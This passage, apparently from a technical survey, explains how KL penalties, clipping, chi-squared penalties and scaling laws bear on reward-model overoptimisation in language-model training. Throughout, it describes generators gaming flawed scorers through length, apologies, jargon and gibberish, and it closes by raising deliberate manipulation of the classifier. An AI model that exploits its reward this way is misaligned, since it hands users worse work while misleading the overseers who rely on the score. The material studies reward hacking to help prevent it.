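The KL penalty prevents full collapse, because at the optimum every text that the reference model can write keeps some probability. Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. Some variety can still disappear, because KL is averaged over the generator's own texts. It therefore heavily penalizes writing texts that are unlikely under the reference model, but only lightly penalizes no longer writing texts that are likely under it. If a generator dropped texts that made up half of the reference model's probability and kept the rest in proportion, its KL would be just 0.69 nats.

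### Training as conditioning on a positive verdict

Suppose the reward is log *p*, where *p* is the classifier's probability that the text has the desired property, and β is 1. Then e^(*r*/β) is simply *p*, and the optimum is

π*(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) *p*(yes|*x*, *y*) / Σ_y′ π_ref(*y*′|*x*) *p*(yes|*x*, *y*′).

By Bayes' rule, this is the reference model's distribution over texts given that the classifier's label is yes. If the three scores are probabilities, multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18. Dividing by their sum, 0.46, gives 0.22 for A and 0.39 each for B and C. Drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each with probability *p* gives the same distribution without any training, and takes about 2.2 draws for each text kept.

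A smaller β strengthens the evidence. With β = 0.5 the weight is *p*², as if there were two independent positive verdicts, and with β = 0.1 it is *p*¹⁰. Korbak and colleagues extend this interpretation to any reward *r*. The reference model is the prior, e^(*r*/β) is the evidence, and the goal of training is to find the generator closest to the posterior. A run can therefore fail because the trainer specified the wrong posterior or because training didn't reach the right one.

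Korbak and colleagues also argue that KL-penalised training works because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward. Maximising reward without a KL term leads to collapse, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence and does not fit the reinforcement-learning framework, gets results comparable to those of KL-penalised training. The argument supports keeping the penalty but, as they acknowledge, offers little help in choosing β. Nor does it explain why expected reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL in Bai and colleagues' experiments. The posterior is also conditional on the classifier's output, not on target quality, so a text that the classifier wrongly passes gains just as much probability as one that it correctly passes.

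### How much a text can gain

How far a wrongly passed text can spread depends on the form of the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, every factor e^(*r*/β) is at least 1, so Z is at least 1 as well, and therefore

π*(*y*|*x*) ≤ e^(1/β) π_ref(*y*|*x*).

At the optimum, no text can be more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. The same limit applies to any set of texts, such as all replies containing a certain phrase, because it applies to each text in the set. The limit is 2.7 for β = 1, 148 for β = 0.2 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, a trick that the reference model uses once in a trillion texts could appear at most once in 45 million. At β = 0.03, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁴, which would allow the same trick to appear in every text.

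The reward log *p* has a different kind of cap. Its factor *p*^(1/β) never exceeds 1, so a text's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/Z. When β = 1, Z is the share of reference texts that pass. If one in a thousand passes, a text can become at most a thousand times more likely.

Log-odds rewards have no such cap, because their factor, (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β), grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Suppose a good text has *p* = 0.9, a meaningless one that exploits the classifier has *p* = 0.9999, and β is 0.2. Relative to their reference probabilities, training on *p* favours the meaningless text over the good one by a factor of 1.65, and training on log *p* by 1.69. With log-odds, the factor is about 1.7 × 10¹⁵. Ziegler and colleagues, who used log-odds from a sentiment classifier, expected incoherent text without the KL penalty. Even with the penalty, the result depends on the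 classifier never giving a *p* extremely close to 1 to a bad text that the reference model could plausibly write.

### Normalising and clipping the reward

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward, since doubling every reward changes the optimum in the same way as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to a variance of 1, so a given β meant roughly the same thing for different reward models. They used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. At the optimum for β = 0.1, the odds of generating one text rather than another that scores one standard deviation lower are about 22,000 times what they were before training.

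Normalising rewards within groups can weaken the KL penalty without the trainer noticing. The original GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation σ but not the KL penalty, which it adds separately. For that prompt, this has the same effect as replacing β with βσ. If four texts have scores of 0.702, 0.702, 0.706 and 0.709, then σ is about 0.003, and a nominal β of 0.05 acts like 0.00015. The cap on *p* as a reward then gives no protection. The penalty is weakest when the classifier's scores differ least, which is also when its errors are most likely to decide the ranking.

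Clipping replaces any reward above a limit with the limit. For example, clipping log-odds at 4.6 gives the same reward to every text with *p* above 0.99, so raising *p* further doesn't increase the reward. Among texts at the limit, the KL penalty favours those that are more probable under the reference model, which are usually more natural. However, a text that reaches 0.99 by exploiting a flaw in the classifier still gets as high a clipped reward as good writing.

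Clipping can also discard real information. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades shares. Its real profits include rare, enormous gains and losses, which an agent trained on clipped profits would have no reason to take into account. This is less of a problem for classifiers, since few people believe a text with *p* = 0.9999 is much better than one with *p* = 0.99.

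### PPO's clipped update

The KL penalty limits how far the generator ends up from its starting point, while PPO's clipping limits how far the generator moves on each batch of texts. Trainers often reuse a batch for several updates, and *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that repeated steps on one batch often cause destructively large updates.

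For each token, let *w* be its probability under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that wrote the batch, and let *A* be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(*w* *A*, clip(*w*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*),

where clip moves *w* to the nearest end of the interval if it falls outside, and ε is often 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 and its advantage is positive. Raising its probability to 0.12 raises the objective, but beyond 0.12 the expression is flat and the token's gradient is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient vanishes once the probability drops below 0.08. The minimum keeps the correction alive in the other direction. If updates to other tokens have pushed a good token down to 0.05, its gradient still pulls it back up.

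Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with a KL penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random controller and 1 is the best result on each task. Without clipping or any penalty, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, mostly because of one task. With clipping, it was 0.70, 0.76 or 0.82, depending on ε. Replacing the clip with a KL penalty towards the previous version gave at most 0.74. The scores don't carry over to text, because these were small networks moving simulated limbs. But the problem of reusing batches also arises with text generators, since Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch of continuations.

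*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region that takes little compute. A trust region is the zone around the old generator where its samples remain a reliable guide. PPO resets this zone for every batch, so clipping limits how much the generator changes per batch but not the total change. A token whose probability rises by 20 percent per batch is 9,100 times as likely after fifty batches, and Ziegler and colleagues' style runs used nearly two thousand batches. The limit is also proportional to a token's current probability, so a rare token can gain much less per batch than a common one. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit so that rare tokens can gain probability faster and the generator keeps exploring.

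### Adding a likelihood loss

Both the KL penalty and the clip act only on replies to the training prompts, so the generator can lose abilities that those prompts never exercise. OpenAI met this problem with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on a reward model, which did worse than before on some public language benchmarks. As Lambert sets out, the remedy was to add the ordinary pretraining objective:

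J = E_π[R(*x*, *y*)] + γ E_d[log π(*d*)],

where *d* is a document from the pretraining corpus and γ is a constant. The second term rewards the generator for continuing to predict ordinary text well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that people preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this mixture to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Models trained without the mixture also beat GPT-3 by a significant margin, so the preference did not depend on the pretraining term. The term also offers little protection against overfitting to the classifier, because a generator could predict ordinary documents well and still answer every training prompt with a phrase that the classifier scores too highly.

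A likelihood term is also useful in DPO, which can otherwise make the preferred text less likely during training. Lambert describes a fix that adds the preferred text's negative log-likelihood, divided by its length, to the loss to keep that text likely in absolute terms.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models*, combined likelihood and classifier more directly. They wanted GPT-2 to write fewer sentences about behaviour that violates social norms. Their loss for a sentence *s* is

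loss(*s*) = L(*s*) + *k* *d* (1 − C(*s*)) L(*s*),

where L(*s*) is the average prediction loss per word, C(*s*) is the classifier's verdict (1 for acceptable, 0 for a violation), *k* sets the strength of the punishment, and *d* shrinks by 0.05 with each round of training. The purpose of the first term is to stop the text from breaking up into incoherent fragments. Multiplying the punishment by L(*s*) keeps the two terms in proportion.

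Peng and colleagues define L(*s*) by the probability of "ground truth" words, but their equations don't make clear which words these are. If they are the words that GPT-2 generated, lowering the loss makes a punished sentence more likely, which is the opposite of the aim. If they come from the story corpus, the punishment trains the generator to imitate the corpus more strongly wherever it produced a punished sentence.

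The norms classifier began as a BERT model trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American children's comic about one badly behaved and one well-behaved boy. Peng and colleagues adapted it to two collections of plots and trained a separate classifier for everyday stories. They also tried classifiers for toxicity and negative sentiment. In each case they trained GPT-2 first on a set of texts and then against the classifier. At least three crowd workers labelled each generated sentence. The table shows the percentage of sentences with the unwanted property and the perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

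| GPT-2 first trained on | Classifier's count | People's count | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday stories | 64 → 26 | 58 → 23 | 81.1 → 83.0 |
| Plots of popular fiction | 81 → 59 | 73 → 53 | 34.3 → 32.3 |
| Science-fiction plots | 35 → 16 | 27 → 18 | 23.9 → 24.5 |
| Toxic comments only | 59 → 28 | 57 → 31 | 54.8 → 62.3 |
| Toxic and other comments, half each | 38 → 25 | 33 → 29 | 50.5 → 60.1 |
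| Negative reviews only | 71 → 45 | 76 → 42 | 83.7 → 83.4 |
| Negative and other reviews, half each | 44 → 35 | 36 → 30 | 91.9 → 90.3 |

People found fewer unwanted sentences in every row, so the generator itself improved, as well as its score. The classifier and the people sometimes disagreed about the size of the improvement. On the mixed comments, the classifier's count fell by 35 percent and the people's count by only 13 percent, a difference that could be chance with 200 test sentences. Perplexity barely changed in the experiments on norms and sentiment but rose by 14 and 19 percent in those on toxicity, so the generator lost some ability to predict text there. The experiments can't show how much the likelihood term contributed, because Peng and colleagues did not train a version without it and also limited the damage by updating only one of GPT-2's twelve attention heads.

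### Entropy bonuses

A generator that concentrates its probability on a few texts too early rarely samples others, and a policy gradient can't reinforce a text that the generator never samples. An entropy bonus discourages this by adding *c* H(π) to the objective, where *c* is a constant and H(π) = −Σ_y π(*y*|*x*) log π(*y*|*x*) is large when the generator spreads its probability widely. Schulman and colleagues include such a term in PPO's full objective to ensure enough exploration, although they left it out of their robotics comparison.

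The KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus, as expanding it shows:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β E_π[log π_ref].

An entropy bonus alone lacks the second term, which rewards texts to which the reference model assigns high probability. With only an entropy bonus, the optimal probability of a text is proportional to e^(*r*/*c*). This doesn't depend on the reference model, so two texts with equal rewards end up equally likely even if one is a sentence and the other a random string of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10¹¹³ different continuations of 24 tokens, almost all of them gibberish. Choosing uniformly among them would give an entropy of 260 nats. Even with a coefficient of 0.01, this would earn a bonus of 2.6, while a perfect text would earn a reward of at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. An entropy bonus for text therefore has to be very small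 or be combined with a KL penalty, and it does not correct the classifier.

### When the scorer's errors have heavy tails

Because KL is an average, a text that is very unlikely under the reference model adds little to the KL if the generator writes it rarely enough. Whether the generator benefits from writing such texts depends on how large the scorer's errors can get. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a text and X is the scorer's error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows. For such errors, they prove that a generator can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no more true value than the reference model.

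Suppose the reference model writes a text overrated by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*³. For *t* = 1,000, this is one text in a billion. A generator that writes such texts 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average score by about 10 points with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.15 nats. For *t* = 1,000,000, it gains the same 10 points by writing such texts once in 100,000, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−*t*) instead, the distribution would not be heavy-tailed, and the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

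Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart. They also argue that holding KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would probably not prevent it. Once the score is high, the generator can raise it further by making its rare bad texts more extreme and offset the extra KL by lowering the quality of its other texts. A bounded reward does rule out catastrophic Goodhart. If the reward is *p*, the error can never exceed 1.

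The outcome is far better when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then grows without limit as the trainer relaxes the penalty, provided true value has no upper limit. To see which case applies in practice, they tested two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, hence light-tailed, but one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings also found nothing worth exploiting. A generator that used the best string in 1 percent of its texts would incur a penalty of over 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of all possible strings, and other reward models may behave differently.

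If errors are usually light-tailed, heavy tails can't be the main reason generators overfit to their scorers. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of text quality. For example, a scorer might judge very good and very bad texts correctly but make large errors on mediocre ones. Its highest scores would then go mostly to overrated mediocre texts, and a generator trained to maximize the score would produce those, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

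### A chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[π/π_ref − 1].

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself, minus one. When the generator writes a text that it has made a thousand times more likely, the value being averaged is 6.9 for KL and 999 for chi-squared. In the heavy-tailed example, moving from the first strategy to the second cut the KL from 0.15 to 0.0003 but would raise chi-squared from about 100,000 to 100 million. A generator's average score can't rise by more than √χ² times the standard deviation of the reference model's scores. As long as that standard deviation is finite, the generator can't make its average score arbitrarily high while keeping chi-squared small.

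The proposal comes with a guarantee. Let *c* now be the correlation between score and true value on the reference model's texts, and let ΔU and ΔV be the generator's average gains in each, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

ΔV ≥ (1/*c*)(ΔU − √((1 − *c*²) χ²)).

With a correlation of 0.8, a score gain of 1.8 standard deviations and a chi-squared of 4, true value must have risen by at least 0.75 standard deviations. If chi-squared is 9, the same score gain guarantees no improvement. A generator reaches a chi-squared of 9 by writing only the best tenth of the reference model's texts, so the guarantee covers fairly small changes. Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, which is about 22,000 at the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed. The average score would then have to rise by 89 standard deviations for the theorem to guarantee any improvement.

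The language-model experiment modestly supports the proposal. A small reward model supplied the score, and a larger one stood in for true value. The figures are medians over five runs at the best penalty strength, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

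Training without a penalty made the generator much worse than not training it at all. Training with either a KL or a chi-squared penalty made it slightly better. Chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread between KL runs, although chi-squared runs varied less. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a trainer normally can't measure.

The differences were larger in tasks with many successive decisions, such as giving insulin to a simulated patient. Small changes in each dose together caused dangerous glucose levels, and penalising changes in the doses failed to improve on the reference policy. Penalising changes in the situations the policy reached worked much better. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a single reply to a prompt, but they differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

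### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

The chi-squared penalty has not replaced the KL penalty. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty towards a reference model as of 2026. He adds that many other stabilising terms appear in one model's training recipe but not in the next.

Some recipes for training on mathematics problems drop the KL penalty, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Dr. GRPO drops it because a program checks the answers, so there is no learned scorer that might misjudge unfamiliar text. DAPO drops it because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Dr. GRPO's reason doesn't apply when a classifier supplies the reward, and DAPO's holds only if the reward can be trusted far from the reference model.

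Training on the generator's own texts may also limit drift without any penalty. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), who found that this kind of training tends to reach a generator close in KL to the original, out of the many that would do well on a new task. In their experiments, the KL between the original and trained models on the new task closely predicted how much ability the model lost on old tasks (R² = 0.96). This helps explain why some recipes can omit the penalty and still keep the model's general abilities. It is less reassuring when the classifier is faulty, because the nearest generator with a high score may be one that exploits the fault.

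## How score and quality come apart

A KL penalty limits how far a generator moves from the reference model, but to set the limit well, the trainer has to know how quality changes with that distance. Measuring this with human ratings would be expensive, because people would have to judge texts from many points in many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Many later studies of overfitting to a classifier have copied their set-up.

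### A gold model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, and its scores defined target quality. Gao and colleagues had a generator write pairs of replies to instructions and marked the reply with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxies, which were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept another 10,000 to test them. The generator was usually a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They then optimised its replies for a proxy's score and used the gold model to measure the result.

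Gao and colleagues optimised against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they left the generator's weights fixed, sampled *n* replies and kept the one the proxy scored highest. In reinforcement learning, they updated the weights with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the untrained generator averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

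One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, the proxy chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. With *n* = 100, it chose a reply about a tornado, which got 0.90 from the proxy and −0.34 from the gold model. With *n* = 30,000, it chose a reply about potholes, which got 0.95 from the proxy and 0.55 from the gold model. The gold model thus scored the pothole reply higher than "A sponge", though few readers would rank them that way. Gold scores for a single prompt often vary this erratically. The curves below are smooth because they average over many prompts.

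### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the untrained generator. For best-of-*n*, the KL depends only on *n*. Rank the reference model's texts by score, and let *u* be a text's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-*n* makes that text *n* *u*^(*n*−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen texts gives

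KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

That is 0.19 nats for *n* = 2, 5.9 for *n* = 1,000 and 10.0 for *n* = 60,000.

If the reference model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average score can rise with the square root of the KL. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each text's probability by e^(*tr*), with *t* = 1/β, which raises the average score by *t*σ² at a KL of *t*²σ²/2. The gain is therefore σ√(2 KL), or about 1.41σ*d*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof that no generator can gain more at the same KL. With a perfect scorer and normally distributed quality, quality would rise linearly with *d*.

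With learned proxies the line bends. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

- best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The coefficient *a* sets the initial climb and *b* sets how strongly the curve bends. The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) for best-of-*n* and *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) for reinforcement learning. The table uses made-up coefficients, with *a* = 1 for both methods, *b* = 0.2 for best-of-*n* and *b* = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, so it illustrates the shapes of the curves but doesn't show which method is better.

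| *d* | KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-*n* | Gain, best-of-*n* | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.45 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 200 billion | 0 | 1.78 |
| 12.2 | 148 | out of reach | – | 0 |

With best-of-*n*, quality peaks at about 1,400 samples, and losing the whole gain would take more samples than anyone could practically generate. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit. Quality changes little near the peak, so stopping somewhat late does little harm, but a run that continues to *d* = 12.2 ends up no better than the untrained generator.

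Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying out several. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. They settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, which kept climbing roughly in proportion to *d*.

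Two methods can reach the same KL without having optimised equally. PPO needed far more KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold score, and also to overfit. A generator can change in ways that add to the KL but affect neither score. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, although PPO started with a larger gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher gold score.

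### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. In the reinforcement-learning runs, *a* hardly changed with the proxy's size, while *b* fell smoothly as it grew. Because *b* appears in an exponent, a modest change in it has a large effect. In the made-up example, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from *d* = 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 3.1.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Repeating the same labels helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that large proxies needed as many labels as small ones to improve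 on guessing. Other experiments at OpenAI had found a different result, so the threshold may be specific to this set-up.

They found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues propose that the highest achievable gain grows with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* texts. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 2*M* texts lies about √(2 log 2*M*) standard deviations above average, and labels can't identify a better text than the best one they cover. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the limit by only 41 percent. The largest useful KL would grow with log *M*.

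To test this, the experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-*n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0 percent, so the data for that proxy show steeply diminishing returns but don't establish the square root. The evidence for the square root was clearer with larger proxies. It is also uncertain how much the extra labels contributed, because every prompt came with 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset therefore covered two prompts and the largest a thousand, and the wider range of prompts may explain much of the improvement. The experiment simulated KL-penalised training by reweighting sampled texts rather than training a generator.

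Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score the generator reached at a given KL but left the gold score unchanged, which is their most awkward result for standard practice. The penalty only made the run settle at a smaller KL, as stopping early would have done. They warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a run. PPO's clipping also slows the generator's movement, even without a penalty. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL. If Gao and colleagues' result holds more widely, a penalty is a convenient way to limit how far the generator moves, but it still needs the right setting and can't make it safe to optimise a flawed score further.

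### The same curve without a separate classifier

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though DPO trains directly on preference pairs and has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-probability gap. They ran each method at seven values of β and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset.

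Win rates rose with KL and then fell. When the penalty was weak, the best generator often appeared a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. The decline therefore began before the generator had seen any example twice, so simple memorisation is an unlikely cause. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their best-of-*n* formula, a quadratic in *d*, fitted about equally well, so these data support a rise and fall but don't determine the curve's exact shape. *RePO* (2025) fitted the same formula to another preference-training method, with the gap between preferred and rejected texts in place of KL.

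Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the generator. Suppose a dataset contains two comparisons of the same two replies, one favouring each, and the reference model considers the replies equally likely. The DPO loss is then minimized whenever the generator also gives them equal probability. It could give each a probability of one half, or give each one in a million and put the rest on a third reply that nobody has judged. Training statistics are little help in spotting this, since DPO and SLiC generators that were better at telling preferred summaries from rejected ones did not write noticeably better summaries.

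The size of the generator mattered here. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference model at the same β and declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO hardly declined. Gao and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started higher and gained less, but peaked at almost the same KL with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses both results alongside older work in which more capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, ending with higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Greater size can help a generator learn the task or find flaws in the reward, and the experiments so far don't show which effect is generally stronger.

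### Tests with other measures of quality

A gold model is also a reward model, and it may share errors with the proxies that learned from it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adds that model judgements are more consistent than human ones. Tests with other measures of quality are therefore valuable. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are either right or wrong, and found that accuracy also rises and then falls as *n* grows.

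Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They prove that for very small KL the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

A√KL + B·KL,

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* curve. If quality is measured in standard deviations, A is √2 times the correlation between score and quality. B depends on the texts whose scores lie far from the average, and is negative when they tend to be worse than average, apart from a correction for lopsided score distributions. Two classifiers with the same correlation can therefore have different curves. A single correlation, which is how developers often report a classifier's accuracy, gives the initial slope but not the bend.

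Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from 30 percent of the rated texts and predicted the gains on the rest more accurately than with A alone. They checked the predictions only up to a KL of 0.10 nats. Even picking the better of two texts produces a KL of 0.19 nats, so the method can't locate the peak of an ordinary training run. A generator they trained with DPO achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL.

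It is disputed how far the hump is inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that true quality in best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as *n* grows, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise then fall, or fall then rise. The paper states the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some of them. Suppose texts are good if their score lies between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent, and bad otherwise. Best-of-*n* then picks a good text 40 percent of the time for *n* = 1, 61 percent for *n* = 3, 5 percent for *n* = 50 and 99 percent for *n* = 5,000, so quality changes direction twice. The theorem does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may be true of many classifiers, but a trainer would have to check.

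The location of a proxy's errors matters as well as their size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with a handful of possible outputs and two proxies that each have a largest error of 0.9. The first proxy overrates outputs that are bad and initially rare. Optimising it raises true quality from 0.31 to 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. The second proxy overrates an output that the generator already writes often. A restricted form of optimisation brought true quality to 0.60 with the first proxy and to 0.04 with the second.

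### Selection on noise

The simplest reason score and quality diverge is that a high score is partly luck. Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-*n* to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The more texts the generator writes, the more likely it is that the chosen one was picked because the classifier overrated it.

Let the score be U = V + X as before, with true quality V and error X independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The expected quality of a text with score *u* is then

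E[V | U = *u*] = *u* Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

If quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a text that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and half the apparent gain is real. If the error has three times the variance of quality, a quarter of the gain is real. But the fraction is always positive, so a higher score means higher expected quality no matter how noisy the score is, and training on it cannot make quality fall.

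This noise lowers *a* and leaves *b* at zero. Equal variances give a correlation of 0.71 between score and quality, and multiplying this by √2 gives 1, the value of *a* in the table. Quality would rise as *d* without limit, while the score, measured in the same units, would rise as 2*d*. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the gap between the proxy's slope and *a* to noise, and concluded that something else must cause the fall in gold score.

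If the errors have heavy tails, so that a few are enormous, the very highest scores go almost entirely to texts with large errors in their favor. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the threshold for selection rises, the average quality of the texts that pass can return to its starting level. Average quality then rises and falls, but errors that are independent of quality can't push it below that level. A text of quality *v* passes a threshold *t* if its error is at least *t* − *v*, so a better text is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. Some generators do end up worse than before training, as Laidlaw and colleagues' did without a penalty, but selection by score can cause this only if the classifier systematically overrates bad texts.

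### Unfamiliar texts and shortcuts

A classifier can make systematic errors on text unlike its training data. For example, Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the classifier may have learned to score longer answers higher, however long they get. A generator that keeps lengthening its answers eventually makes them too long for readers, and the classifier has no examples of such answers to correct its scoring. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind explain most of the fall in gold score, and hence most of *b*. They also think larger proxies have a smaller *b* because they score unfamiliar text more accurately. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading reward models can score gibberish above good answers.

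A shortcut is a feature that correlates with quality in the training data without causing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a classifier may treat length as a sign of information, and a generator can then raise its score by adding words that carry no information. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. Gao and colleagues expect a harmless shortcut to behave like noise, since it only wastes effort. A shortcut becomes harmful when the feature displaces something better, as when a generator apologises instead of answering.

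Blocking one shortcut may not be enough to prevent overfitting. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, quality still rose and then fell as KL increased. They also found that the length of a generator's texts predicted its implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and better under tight KL limits than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest features.

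In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions used several shortcuts at once. Its answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. Of 320 held-out questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only 4. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a set of 84 questions fell from 50 to 33 percent.

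The KL of 0.007 nats logged at step 45 is probably an average per token, because a KL of that size over whole answers could change accuracy by at most √(0.007/2), or about 6 percentage points. The total for a long answer would be hundreds of times larger, so the logged figure makes the peak seem much earlier than it was relative to Gao and colleagues' runs. A KL limit copied from one paper to another may be in the wrong units.

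Gao and colleagues also noted that a generator might deliberately manipulate its classifier. They thought their own models were too weak to do this, but warned that their curves might not hold for more capable ones.

### Checks that expose overfitting

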